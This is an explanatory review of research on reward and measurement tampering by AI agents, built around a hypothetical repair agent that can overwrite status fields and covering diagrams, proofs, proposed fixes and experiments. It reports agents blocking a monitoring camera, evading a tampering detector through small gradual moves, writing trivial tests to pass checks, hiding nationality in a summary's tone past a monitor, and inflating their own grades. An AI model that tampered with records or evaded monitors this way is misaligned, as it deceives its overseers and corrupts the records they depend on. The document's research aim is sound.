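An agent also uses observations to decide what to do next, so tampering with them can worsen its decisions and reduce its reward. Suppose only the agent sees the image from a diagnostic camera. The image affects the reward only through the agent's later actions, so the agent gains by wiping the lens but not by covering it with a photograph. More generally, according to Everitt and colleagues, if every path from an observation to a reward passes through the agent's own actions, the agent's only instrumental goal for the observation is to make it more informative. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) adds the condition that the observation must also have some other link to the reward, because otherwise it would tell the agent nothing useful.

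| Who reads the observation | What the agent can gain by changing it |
|---|---|
| Only the agent | Better information for its later actions |
| The agent and the reward function | Higher reward, usually at the cost of worse information |
| Only the reward function | Higher reward, with no loss of information |

Suppose the repair agent and the scoring program share one vibration sensor. The agent's average reward is 0.7 per ticket without tampering, and 1.0 if it freezes the sensor at "normal" for a day. The sensor works again the next day, but the agent has missed a day of readings. If the missing readings cut its success rate from 0.7 to 0.3, it gains 0.3 per ticket on the first day and loses 0.4 on the second, so tampering reduces its total reward. If its success rate falls only to 0.5, it loses 0.2 on the second day, so tampering increases its total reward.

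The shared sensor only partly restrains the agent. If the agent can freeze the sensor permanently, it earns the full reward every day, and it then needs to know which machines are broken only if something could interrupt that reward.

Even this restraint disappears when the record is separate from the agent's own source of information, as it is with most logs, dashboards and ticket databases. The agent learns about the machine from its own diagnostics, and a different program reads the status field. The agent can therefore falsify the field and still know exactly which machines are broken. Ring and Orseau needed a similar separation for their survival result, in which the agent altered its reward but kept an accurate view of everything else.

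Companies that monitor an agent usually keep its performance record separate from its working data. This is good practice if the agent can't reach the record, but if the agent can write to it, the separation removes one of the agent's few reasons not to tamper with it.

### Two paths to "repaired"

The repair agent with write access has this diagram:

action → machine → status field → reward

action → status field → reward

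The direct arrow from the action to the status field is shorthand for the route through Θ^O. Suppose an honest repair attempt leads to "repaired" 70% of the time, and overwriting the field always does. The agent's expected reward per ticket is then 0.7 for attempting the repair and 1.0 for overwriting, so its best policy is to overwrite.

The formal test changes one variable at a time to the value it would have had after an honest attempt. If the status field is changed this way, the expected reward falls from 1.0 to 0.7, so the agent has an incentive to control the field. If the field stays overwritten and the machine's condition is changed instead, the reward stays at 1.0, so the agent has no incentive to control the machine. The directed path from the machine to the reward makes such an incentive possible but doesn't guarantee it, and here the missing incentive is the one the company wanted.

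If we delete the direct arrow, an attempted overwrite earns no reward and an honest repair attempt earns 0.7, so the agent's best policy is to repair. The agent again has an incentive to control the machine, because the reward would fall from 0.7 to 0 if the machine were in the condition it would have had without repair. Deleting the arrow can represent locking the database or making the reward independent of the writable field.

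The status field is still on a path after the deletion, because it passes information about the machine to the scoring program. The agent still gains from a field that reads "repaired", but it can get one only by acting on the machine. Even a sound design therefore has a path through the record, so the path to look for is the one through Θ^O.

Deleting the arrow does not prevent the restarts described earlier, because that shortcut works by changing the state of the world and leaves the observation node as the designer intended.

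Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, reaches a similar result with an agent that reports on its own work. The company pays a bonus for each claimed success, and effort lowers the agent's utility. When nobody verifies the outcome, any positive bonus makes "success" the agent's best report, whatever the outcome was. The agent then receives the bonus regardless of effort, so the bonus gives it no reason to try. Verification forces the claim to match the outcome, which amounts to deleting the arrow from the agent to the claim.

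The size of the gain depends on numbers that are not in the diagram. Suppose an overwrite succeeds with probability q, and a failed overwrite earns no reward. On an average ticket, overwriting beats an honest attempt only if q is above 0.7. On a ticket for a machine the agent knows it can't fix, honest work earns no reward, so overwriting has a higher expected reward at any q above zero unless there is a penalty. The diagram is the same in both cases. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in *Agent Incentives* that their results don't help compare the strength of incentives.

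### What a delay adds

So far the agent has made one decision per ticket. But if it keeps acting once an hour, it makes 24 more decisions before the 24-hour check, and if it has write access, each of those decisions has its own path through the observation node to the reward.

A delay also lets an agent use one action to prepare for another. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind study, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use causal influence diagrams to analyse an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, which maximises the sum of present and future rewards. They prove that at each step this agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward until the task ends. An early action that earns no reward itself can increase the total reward by weakening a later measurement.

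Their Camera Dropbox experiment contains a plan of this kind. An agent on a grid is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the task when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. If it first blocks the camera's view with one box, the task continues after the other drops in, and the agent can score with both.

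Suppose the honest route takes n steps and the tampering route takes k more. The honest route earns a reward of 1 − 0.01n and the tampering route earns 2 − 0.01(n + k), so tampering earns more whenever k is less than 100. On a small grid it nearly always does, but only an agent that looks far enough ahead can discover this. Farquhar and colleagues trained agents with different planning horizons, meaning the number of future steps whose rewards count. The agent with a one-step horizon, which also received extra reward for moves an overseer would approve of, did not learn to block the camera, but agents with longer horizons did. The cause is clear in this toy world because the researchers could vary the horizon directly.

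Delay therefore creates a trade-off for the company. Waiting 90 days to check would expose the restarts, but it also gives the agent 90 days instead of one to find a way to write to the field. If the agent has a 1% chance of finding one each day, its chance of doing so before the check rises from 1% to about 60%, so the company needs to protect the record better if it checks later.

### The arrow that designers cannot draw

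The simplest fix would be to base the reward directly on the real outcome, shown in the diagram as an arrow from the outcome to the reward with no record in between. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain why developers usually can't do this. They divide a diagram's variables into observable ones, which a given party sees directly, and latent ones, which it doesn't. Developers can't base feedback directly on a variable that is latent for them, so such a variable has no arrow to the training reward.

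Their example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. The reports include temperature, rainfall and wind speed but not sunshine. Sunshine affects these measurements, so the AI may be able to infer it from them, but the developers can't check whether its answers about sunshine are true. In the repair company example, "properly repaired" corresponds to sunshine, and "running after 24 hours" corresponds to one of the measurements.

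Friedl and colleagues then suppose that the station's wind gauge jams and always shows no wind. If another station's readings determine the reward, a sufficiently capable AI that knows about the fault stops repeating the faulty report and estimates the wind from other evidence. If the reward compares answers with the faulty report, "no wind" earns the highest reward even in a gale. The jam changes the observation node by accident, without any tampering. Whether a capable system corrects the error or repeats it depends on where the arrow into the reward starts.

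This work extends the diagrams from what an agent does to what it reports. It also proves that no training method that relies only on feedback about an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback in training is correct. An agent that gives the answers its evaluators would accept can behave exactly like an honest one as long as those answers are also the honest ones.

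### Choices and facts outside the graph

The graph doesn't show what counts as the observation node or which range of settings is intended, so someone has to decide both. For example, if the repair agent recalibrates a temperature sensor that has drifted, its action follows the same path, A₁ → Θ^O₂ → O₂ → R₂, as faking the reading would.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) identifies several good reasons an assistant can have to interfere with what a person sees, even when their goals match. The assistant may hide some observations to communicate private information, as when a repair agent suppresses forty trivial alerts so that a supervisor notices the urgent one. If the person chooses by immediate reward, the assistant may also interfere to learn their preferences, though it has no need to if the person can state them directly. A blanket rule against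 changing observations would therefore forbid some useful behaviour along with the tampering.

The graph also has to be right. Leaving out an arrow assumes that one variable has no direct effect on another, and the analyst can be wrong about that. If the repair agent can persuade a technician to close a ticket, there is a path from the action through the technician to the status field, even if nobody thought to draw the technician. Permissions can also change, and a software update can add an arrow after the safety review. *Agent Incentives* notes that causal diagrams struggle to represent relationships that change over time. The model of reward tampering also assumes well-defined channels for the agent's actions and observations, which is easier to defend for a gridworld than for an agent with a web browser and a company email account.

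In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language-model agent builds a causal influence diagram of its task before it acts, uses the diagram to choose its actions, and revises it as it learns more. People can then inspect the diagram to see how the agent represents the task, but they won't find a tampering path there if the agent overlooks it or leaves it out.

A correct path in the diagram doesn't show whether the agent can use it. Carey and colleagues write that incentive analysis predicts behaviour "imperfectly", on the assumption that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. Everitt and colleagues leave open how much intelligence this takes. It might require advanced causal reasoning, but an agent could also find the overwrite by chance, and training could then reinforce it.

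A causal diagram that shows an incentive to tamper does not show whether the agent will act on it, and Su criticises the method for this. Su calls the analysis descriptive and argues that an incentive has no effect unless it enters the agent's decision. In an experiment with two language models and 60 tasks, incentives described in the prompt had no detectable effect on verified success (p = 0.62, so chance could easily explain the difference). This is a fair warning against predicting behaviour from a diagram alone. It is weaker evidence about reward in training, which can change what an agent does without the agent ever reading or thinking about an incentive. Whether a trained system tampers with its record when it can depends on what its training reinforced.

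## Can rewards be designed so that tampering no longer pays?

Isolation or encryption can keep an agent from tampering with the record, but Everitt and colleagues don't expect either to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable. They therefore look for rewards that an agent would have no reason to corrupt even if it could. Researchers have proposed several such rewards, but each removes the gain from tampering only under some assumption about what the agent can't corrupt or what the designer already knows, and that assumption is usually hard to satisfy.

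### Rewarding the whole history

In the repair example, the scoring program reads only one field. It could instead read everything the agent has done and observed since the start of the ticket.

Suppose the company knows a fixed procedure that reliably repairs a certain machine: open the panel, replace the fuse, restart. A reward function based on the whole history can reward the agent only as long as its actions match the procedure. Overwriting the status field departs from the procedure, so it ends the reward whatever the field shows. Everitt and colleagues give the general result that if some deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action after the same history) reliably does the task, then some history-based reward function avoids measurement tampering. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, that function rewards only one sequence of moves: up, right, then staying put.

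This is of little practical use, as they acknowledge, because a company that can write down the whole procedure could program it directly and skip the training. The company needs a function that recognises a repaired machine however the agent repaired it, and such a function has to judge from observations that the agent may have falsified. A reliable policy may not even exist. If faults vary from machine to machine, the right procedure depends on what the agent observes, so the observations have to carry some information about the fault. The history also doesn't help against reward-function tampering, because the original function can't withhold points once the agent has replaced it.

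### Rewarding what the agent believes

Hibbard started from the fact that people can avoid deluding themselves. While writing, he could not see his dogs, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged their happiness from that belief. If he watched a film that evening, he would see and hear events that were not real, but this would not change what he believed about the dogs.

His agent first infers the most probable model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of that model. The model includes the agent's own actions, so an agent that tapes a photograph over a lens can work out that the image now shows the photograph and not the scene behind it.

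Suppose the repair agent overwrites a status field without touching the machine, and under its model the machine then has a 2% chance of working. If utility is 1 for a working machine and 0 for a broken one, the overwrite has an expected utility of 0.02, compared with 0.7 for an honest attempt that succeeds 70% of the time.

Everitt and colleagues restate the idea as belief-based rewards. The reward function takes as input the agent's belief state, the internal summary of its history that it uses to predict its next observation. Observations then affect the reward only by informing the agent's beliefs.

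Basing rewards on the agent's beliefs moves the problem to the predictive model, which turns observations into beliefs. Suppose a belief state consists of two numbers, the probability that a machine works and the probability that it is broken. An agent that is 90% sure the machine works has the belief state (0.9, 0.1). After further training, the model might store the numbers in the opposite order, so the same belief would appear as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still uses the first number would now give a high reward when the agent believes the machine is broken. An agent that foresees how retraining would change its later behaviour has a reason to preserve its present model, and might resist retraining.

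Everitt and colleagues describe a variant without this incentive. This agent plans as if it would choose all its later actions with its current model, and scores imagined futures with that model too. Changing the model can't raise a score computed this way, so the agent has no instrumental goal of altering or protecting the model. The proof assumes that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. A drawback is that the agent also has no reason to guard its model against accidental damage.

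The reward function still has to interpret the agent's beliefs. In a neural network, a belief state may be a long list of unlabelled numbers. If the reward function misreads some belief states, the agent can earn reward by getting into them. Everitt and colleagues point out that the variant at least keeps the relation between world and belief stable, which makes interpretation possible in principle. Extracting a model's beliefs in a usable form is a separate research problem.

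The belief state may also lack the information the company wants. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent whether a machine is properly repaired only if some later observation could reveal this. The company can partly correct for this by rewarding the agent only when it is clear that the machine works, which gives the agent a reason to produce evidence that it does.

Hibbard's version has a similar gap. The designer has to specify "a working machine", perhaps with text and images, before the agent has learned its model. The specification must then match some structure in that model. If it matches nothing, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard supports the approach with two worked examples and says he has not proved it for any broad class of agents.

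### Treating reward as evidence

Reinforcement learning was supposed to avoid the need to specify the goal in advance. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) therefore keeps the reward signal but uses it differently. The agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function, which represents what the designer wants, and tries to maximise that function.

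An agent that treats reward readings as evidence about its goal can still benefit from forging them if it takes every reading at face value. In Everitt and Hutter's example, a chess program is unsure of its goal. It assigns a 2/3 chance that losing is worth −1 and a 1/3 chance that losing is worth +1. Both hypotheses value a neutral position at 0. If the program loses on purpose and jams its reward sensor at +1, the reading fits only the second hypothesis. The program becomes certain that losing is good and values the loss at +1, which is better than the neutral position. In effect, it chooses the goal that is easiest to satisfy and forges the evidence for it. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent of this kind assigns every action the same value as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

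They fix this by having the agent compare two forecasts of its reward:

- B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward r in state s, according to the agent's model of the world, including its sensors.
- C(r | s) is the probability that state s deserves reward r, according to the agent's beliefs about the goal.

The agent may take an action only if the two forecasts agree for every reward and every state the action might lead to. With the sensor jammed, the first forecast gives +1 a probability of 1 and the second gives it 1/3, so the action is forbidden. Losing with a working sensor is allowed, but its value is (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(+1) = −1/3, so the program chooses the neutral position instead.

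Under this constraint, the observed reward drops out of the calculation, and the value of an action a becomes

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s),

summed over states s and possible utility functions u. The agent can still learn from rewards, but it can't choose an action because of what the reward will "teach" it.

One advantage of this method is that the designer doesn't have to list the actions that count as tampering. Everitt and Hutter tested it on a toy problem with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor read 3, the maximum, regardless of the situation. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with a working sensor.

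The method depends on the two forecasts agreeing whenever the sensor works. To arrange this, Everitt and Hutter suggest fitting the agent's beliefs about the goal to a few states in which the designer is sure the sensor is accurate. Two well-chosen states were enough in the toy problem, where the true goal was one of ten known functions. How to do this for a goal such as "keep the machines properly repaired" is much less clear. The theory covers only one action followed by one reward. The test can also pass a broken sensor, because a sensor stuck at 0 gives exactly the predicted reading in a neutral position.

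### When any reading may be false

A year later, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked how well any agent could do if some of its rewards were false and it didn't know which. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns this into the reward the agent observes. They measure failure by regret, how much less true reward the agent collects than the best policy for that world would.

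If every corruption function is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, in which the true reward of every state is 1 minus its original value and the corruption function is adjusted so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If it earns a total true reward of g over t steps in the first world, it earns t − g in the mirror world.

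Let M be the most that any policy could earn in the first world and m the least. The most any policy could earn in the mirror world is then t − m. The agent's regrets are

M − g in the first world, and (t − m) − (t − g) = g − m in the mirror world.

These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. The worst policy has a regret of M − m.

For the repair agent, "repaired" might mean in one world that a machine works and in the mirror world that it is broken. If everything else the agent observes is the same in both worlds, it cannot tell which one it is in, however intelligent it is.

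Real corruption is more limited, but limits alone may not help. Everitt and colleagues next assumed that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that most risky states have a reasonable true reward. Even with at most two corrupt states, an agent that uses reward as evidence can have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, it could lose an average of 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. After exploring everything, the agent settles on the state whose reading looks best to it, which may be corrupt. The constrained chess program has more information, because its beliefs about the goal already fit the readings from uncorrupted states.

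In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so it cannot check a falsely high reading against other information. The solution is to let it cross-check by also learning about states it is not in, for example by asking a supervisor. The paper's example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them corrupts the information it receives there.

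| What the agent can learn about | Information received in state 1 | Information received in state 2 | True rewards still possible (state 1, state 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its current state | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Both states | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |

In the second row, any other answer would mean that both states had corrupted the information. More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward as long as it can assess each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. If at most two states are corrupt, for example, assessments from five different states are enough, because at least three will be correct and the agent can take the majority value. Under these conditions, the agent's average regret falls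 to zero over time.

A safe state might be a laboratory where engineers have checked the equipment and a supervisor can evaluate what the agent did elsewhere. Majority voting is harder to rely on. If one write to the database changes the dashboard, the log and the customer's confirmation, all three count as a single source. The theorem also treats tampering as entering a corrupt state that the agent can later leave. An agent that builds a delusion box around itself remains corrupted wherever it goes, and Everitt and colleagues list that case as an open question.

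"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" suggests weakening the agent's pursuit of reward where cross-checking is impossible. A quantilising agent picks at random from the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward. If 0.1% of states are corrupt and good states are plentiful, its average regret is at most 1 − (1 − √0.001)², or about 0.06. In a small gridworld with one corrupt tile, a standard learning agent got stuck on that tile and earned an average true reward of about 0.01 per step. Depending on the threshold, quantilising agents earned between 0.05 and 0.38 when there was one good tile, and between 0.67 and 0.77 when there were four.

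Random choice helps when false successes are rarer than real ones. It would do little for the repair company, whose agent can overwrite the field on every ticket.

### Asking about an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea of learning about one situation while in another into a training method for neural networks. A supervisor gives each proposed action an approval score that accounts for its long-term consequences. At every step, the agent's policy draws two actions independently. The agent carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. The score trains the policy only on the action the agent asked about.

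Suppose the supervisor scores repairing at 1 and tampering at 0, and tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives at that step. If the agent asks the supervisor to score the action it takes, tampering receives 10 and repairing receives 1, so training favours tampering. Now suppose the agent draws the action it asks about separately from the action it takes, and takes the tampering action with probability p. A question about repairing then receives 1 + 10p on average, and a question about tampering receives 10p. Repairing scores 1 higher on average for any value of p. The agent may still corrupt its scores by accident, but the corruption no longer favours the action that caused it.

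The cancellation works only if tampering shifts the answers to all questions by the same amount. It fails for what the paper calls self-aggrandising actions, which raise the score only for questions about themselves. For example, an agent might persuade its supervisor that overwriting status fields is good practice. Uesato and colleagues think the assumption of an equal shift is too strong for many real settings. Their method also requires a supervisor who can accurately judge an action nobody has taken, which may be harder than judging one whose results are visible.

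They tested the method in *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a simulator in which tampering is physically possible. Most simulators deliver the reward through a channel outside the simulated world, where the agent can't touch it. *REALab* instead stores the feedback in the world itself, as the distance between two blocks. The agent can push the blocks or carry them off. Moving one block falsifies the next reading, and moving the other falsifies every later reading.

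The agent's task was to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1 point each. A large apple behind a door was worth 10 but ended the episode, so the best plan was to gather the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. They used a network already trained on the true rewards in place of a human supervisor.

They used two standard learning methods: Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly.

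| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward the agent can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

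In the baseline (last row), an agent that gains nothing from moving the blocks still disturbs them in 6% of episodes. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate.

Much of the improvement came from approval alone. An approval score already accounts for the future, so the agent only has to maximise its next score and has no reason to plan ahead for tampering. In the videos, the approval-trained agent gathered apples as intended until its route passed a block, and then it picked the block up. Decoupling removed much of this opportunistic tampering.

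A more obvious remedy, penalising detected tampering, can teach an agent to evade the detector. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to recognise tampering, subtracted points when it flagged possible tampering, and ended the episode when it put the probability above 50%. The detector caught every tampering episode by an agent that had not been trained against it. But an agent trained against it learned to shift each block a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the cut-off in 46% of episodes.

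### Rewarding a forecast

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a Google DeepMind method, also relies on short-sightedness. For each step, the agent receives the immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. Training ignores whatever happens after that step. Farquhar and colleagues analysed the method's incentives with causal diagrams.

Suppose the repair agent orders a spare part on Monday and fits it on Friday. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the order because the ticket succeeds on Friday. It would also credit a Monday request for the database password if the agent used the password on Friday to overwrite the field. Under MONA, the order earns credit because the overseer can see why a part would help, but the password request earns none unless the overseer can see a good use for it. This is true even if the overseer doesn't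 suspect tampering.

In the camera experiment described earlier, an agent can score with two boxes instead of one by blocking the camera. The forecasts came from a policy that does the task without blocking it. With perfect forecasts, the one-step agent earned just under 1 point, while the agents that blocked the camera earned just under 2. MONA therefore reduced the recorded reward by nearly half here, and all of the difference came from tampering.

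The researchers then added random noise to the forecasts. The one-step agent became less reliable at the task, and with noisier forecasts an agent needed a longer planning horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for the task but too short for the camera trick. The researchers could find this range because they could see what was really happening on the grid, but a company that relies on the camera would have to guess it.

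Farquhar and colleagues also trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two tasks with two steps each. In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, which the researchers graded with those tests. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how thorough they were. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every answer was the same, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its recorded scores were high, but it did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA had lower recorded scores but wrote better programs. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

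In the second task, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others, and the monitor almost never penalised it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's accuracy fell sharply, while the MONA-trained model's stayed the same.

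Approval has to be based on a forecast of the outcome, not on the outcome itself, even a simulated one. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with a simulation in which a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision and the result determined the approval. The model went back to hiding nationality in the tone, because this steered the frozen copy to the profitable decision. If approval depends on outcomes, it rewards whatever produces them, including tampering.

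This limits what a MONA-trained agent can achieve, because it won't learn excellent plans that its overseer can't understand, just as it won't learn harmful ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and advised more monitoring first.

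MONA also does not prevent tampering that takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises the expected tests and returns the stored answers. The repair agent can change a status field with one write, so if its immediate reward includes a reading of that field, overwriting it still increases the reward. The agent could also get a better forecast by misleading the overseer.

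In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a different objection to short-sighted training. He argued that a model may learn to pursue goals over many steps even if training never rewarded it for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this could happen. MONA removes a reason for a model to learn such plans but does not guarantee that it won't follow them.

Of the six proposals, only MONA's paper includes experiments on language models, and the model did not alter an existing record in either of them. The experiment that involved blocking a sensor used a simple planner on a grid. Uesato and colleagues trained neural networks, but with simulated approval and about 100 million steps of experience, far more than any human supervisor could score. The gridworld experiments on corrupted rewards tested random choice but not cross-checking, which is supported by a theorem. Value reinforcement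 learning was tested on a toy problem with 20 states, and history-based and belief-based rewards are supported by arguments and small worked examples.

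## Does training on recorded outcomes teach systems to tamper?

The reward designs described so far are meant to remove an agent's reason to tamper. They matter most if trained agents act on such reasons. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner disputed that they do. He argued that reward is a signal the training algorithm uses to strengthen whatever the agent was doing when the reward arrived, rather than a goal the agent reads and pursues.

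Turner gives the example of a person who eats pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it. Most of those thoughts were about the friends, the shop and the food. Thoughts about reward grow stronger only if the person was having them. Now suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. The robot may come to understand what the button does, but its past rewards strengthened decisions about trash, so it has no obvious motive to seize the button. It even has a reason not to press it, because doing so would retrain it to care about something other than trash.

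The essay concedes that if the robot bumps into the button by accident early in training, the reward makes it more likely to press the button again. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do. But a repair agent with write access to the ticket database can change the recorded outcomes from its first day.

Training could therefore teach a habit of tampering without teaching a desire for reward, and the objection applies only to the desire. A model would be evidence against the objection if it tampered in ways training had never rewarded, gave up a task to get reward, or changed its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader changed. If models tamper only in ways that training has already rewarded, the objection holds, although the company's records are still wrong.

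### Trying, paying and credit

Training can teach an agent to tamper only if the agent tries tampering during training, the altered record increases its reward, and the training method assigns credit for that increase to the tampering.

Suppose the repair agent overwrites the status field with probability p and otherwise attempts an honest repair. Overwriting always earns 1 and an honest attempt earns 0.7 on average. Under the basic policy-gradient rule, the average push towards overwriting is proportional to

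p(1 − p)(1 − 0.7).

If the agent never overwrites a field, p is 0 and the push is also 0, however much the agent could gain. At p = 0.001 the push is about 0.0003, and at p = 0.5 it is 0.075, which is 250 times as strong. Tampering can therefore stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. The last factor is the difference in reward, so the push would reverse if audits and penalties brought the average reward for overwriting below 0.7.

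Delay affects the third condition. Many training methods discount later rewards, for instance by 1% per step. A reward that arrives 24 steps after the overwrite counts for 79% of its value, and one that arrives 500 steps later counts for less than 1%. But a company can easily remove this obstacle without meaning to. If it stores each ticket's history and attaches the reward when the 24-hour check comes in, its software links the reward to the right ticket. Methods that give every action in an episode the same final score don't discount. They also strengthen irrelevant actions in that episode, but the effects on those actions average out over many tickets, while overwriting keeps appearing in the high-scoring ones.

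### A model that grades itself

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) let language models set their own reward, which made all three conditions easy to meet. They first proved when tampering is the best policy. In their proof, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) sets how much each later step counts. A tampering action is available in every state and always produces an observed reward of 1, while an honest action has an expected reward of at most r < 1.

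An agent that tampers at every step earns

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

and no policy can earn more. An agent that acts honestly now earns at most r at this step and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards. Tampering now is therefore better by at least

1/(1 − γ) − r − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r,

which is above zero. For the repair agent, each honest step costs at least 0.3.

The proof assumes that the agent can always tamper again, so nobody ever locks the database or switches the agent off. It also describes the best policy, and training may not find that policy. To see what training does find, Africa and Ting took two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with about 8 and 7 billion parameters, and trained them under three conditions:

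- **Control:** the model answers, and an external score of the answer is its reward.
- **Honest:** the model answers and then grades its own answer, but training ignores the grade and uses the external score.
- **Selfgrade:** the model answers and grades itself in the same way, and the grade is its reward.

The second and third conditions differ only in whether the grade determines the reward, so any extra inflation in the third comes from tying the reward to the grade, not from self-grading itself.

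The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence each. For the summaries, the external score was ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Each run had 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

On summaries, Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. With external rewards, its accuracy was about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when training rewarded the self-grade and about 0.55 when training ignored it. More than half of the inflation was therefore present without any incentive, and rewarding the self-grade accounts for the other 0.37. On arithmetic and film reviews, inflation was close to zero or negative when training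 ignored the self-grade, but on film reviews it was about 0.20 when training rewarded it.

Africa and Ting suggest that grades were most inflated for summaries because honest work on an ambiguous task has a lower expected reward, so the certain reward from a high grade becomes attractive sooner. This fits the policy-gradient formula, in which the push toward the better-rewarded action grows with the difference in reward. The models also overrated their summaries before grades earned any reward, so training had plenty of high grades to reinforce.

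But the inflation figures are hard to compare between tasks. A grade can't exceed 1, so a model with an accuracy of 0.05 can inflate by up to 0.95, while a model with an accuracy of 0.80 can inflate by at most 0.20. The lower figure for film reviews therefore need not mean that the models exaggerated less. ROUGE also gives low scores to good summaries that use different words from the reference, so some of the 0.55 may reflect harsh scoring instead of overconfidence.

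A study this small can show that rewarding a model for a record it writes itself corrupts the record, but it can't show much about how larger agents would behave. To tamper, a model only had to write a higher number, and because that number was the whole reward, the quality of the summary didn't affect the reward. Training reinforced high grades, so the model learned to give them. Turner's account predicts the same result without assuming that the model wants reward. Mistral still reached an accuracy of about 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a false record doesn't always mean that the agent has stopped doing the work.

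### When solving the task pays more

Africa and Ting's proof covers cases where tampering is the best policy. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested a case where the best policy still does the task, but the agents failed anyway.

In the main task, an agent on a small grid has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Metoyer added a satisfaction signal modelled on hunger. The agent has three needs, which are to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows until the agent relieves it. The agent's drive D is the sum of the squares of its needs, and its extra reward at each step is the fall in D. Over an episode, the intermediate values cancel:

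(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … = D₀ − D_T,

where T is the last step. The total can't exceed the starting drive, which is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Some researchers have proposed bounded signals of this kind as safer targets, since an agent can gain only so much by exploiting one.

Metoyer then gave the agent a button that resets all three needs to zero. Pressing it is measurement tampering because it falsifies the reward function's input. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75, whether or not it presses the button. On each of 200 layouts, the agent could earn at least 1.46 in total by taking some route to the goal. On the best such routes, it pressed the button once or twice and then solved the task.

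Metoyer trained agents 20 times per setting with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. A run counted as solved if the agent reached the goal in at least 90% of episodes late in training.

| Reward and button | Runs solved, out of 20 | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 | no button |
| Satisfaction signal added | 20 | no button |
| Signal and free button | 1 | 6.1% |
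| Signal and button costing 0.01 per press | 3 | 4.3% |
| Signal and button costing 0.1 per press | 20 | 1.0% |
| Signal and button costing 1 per press | 20 | 0% |

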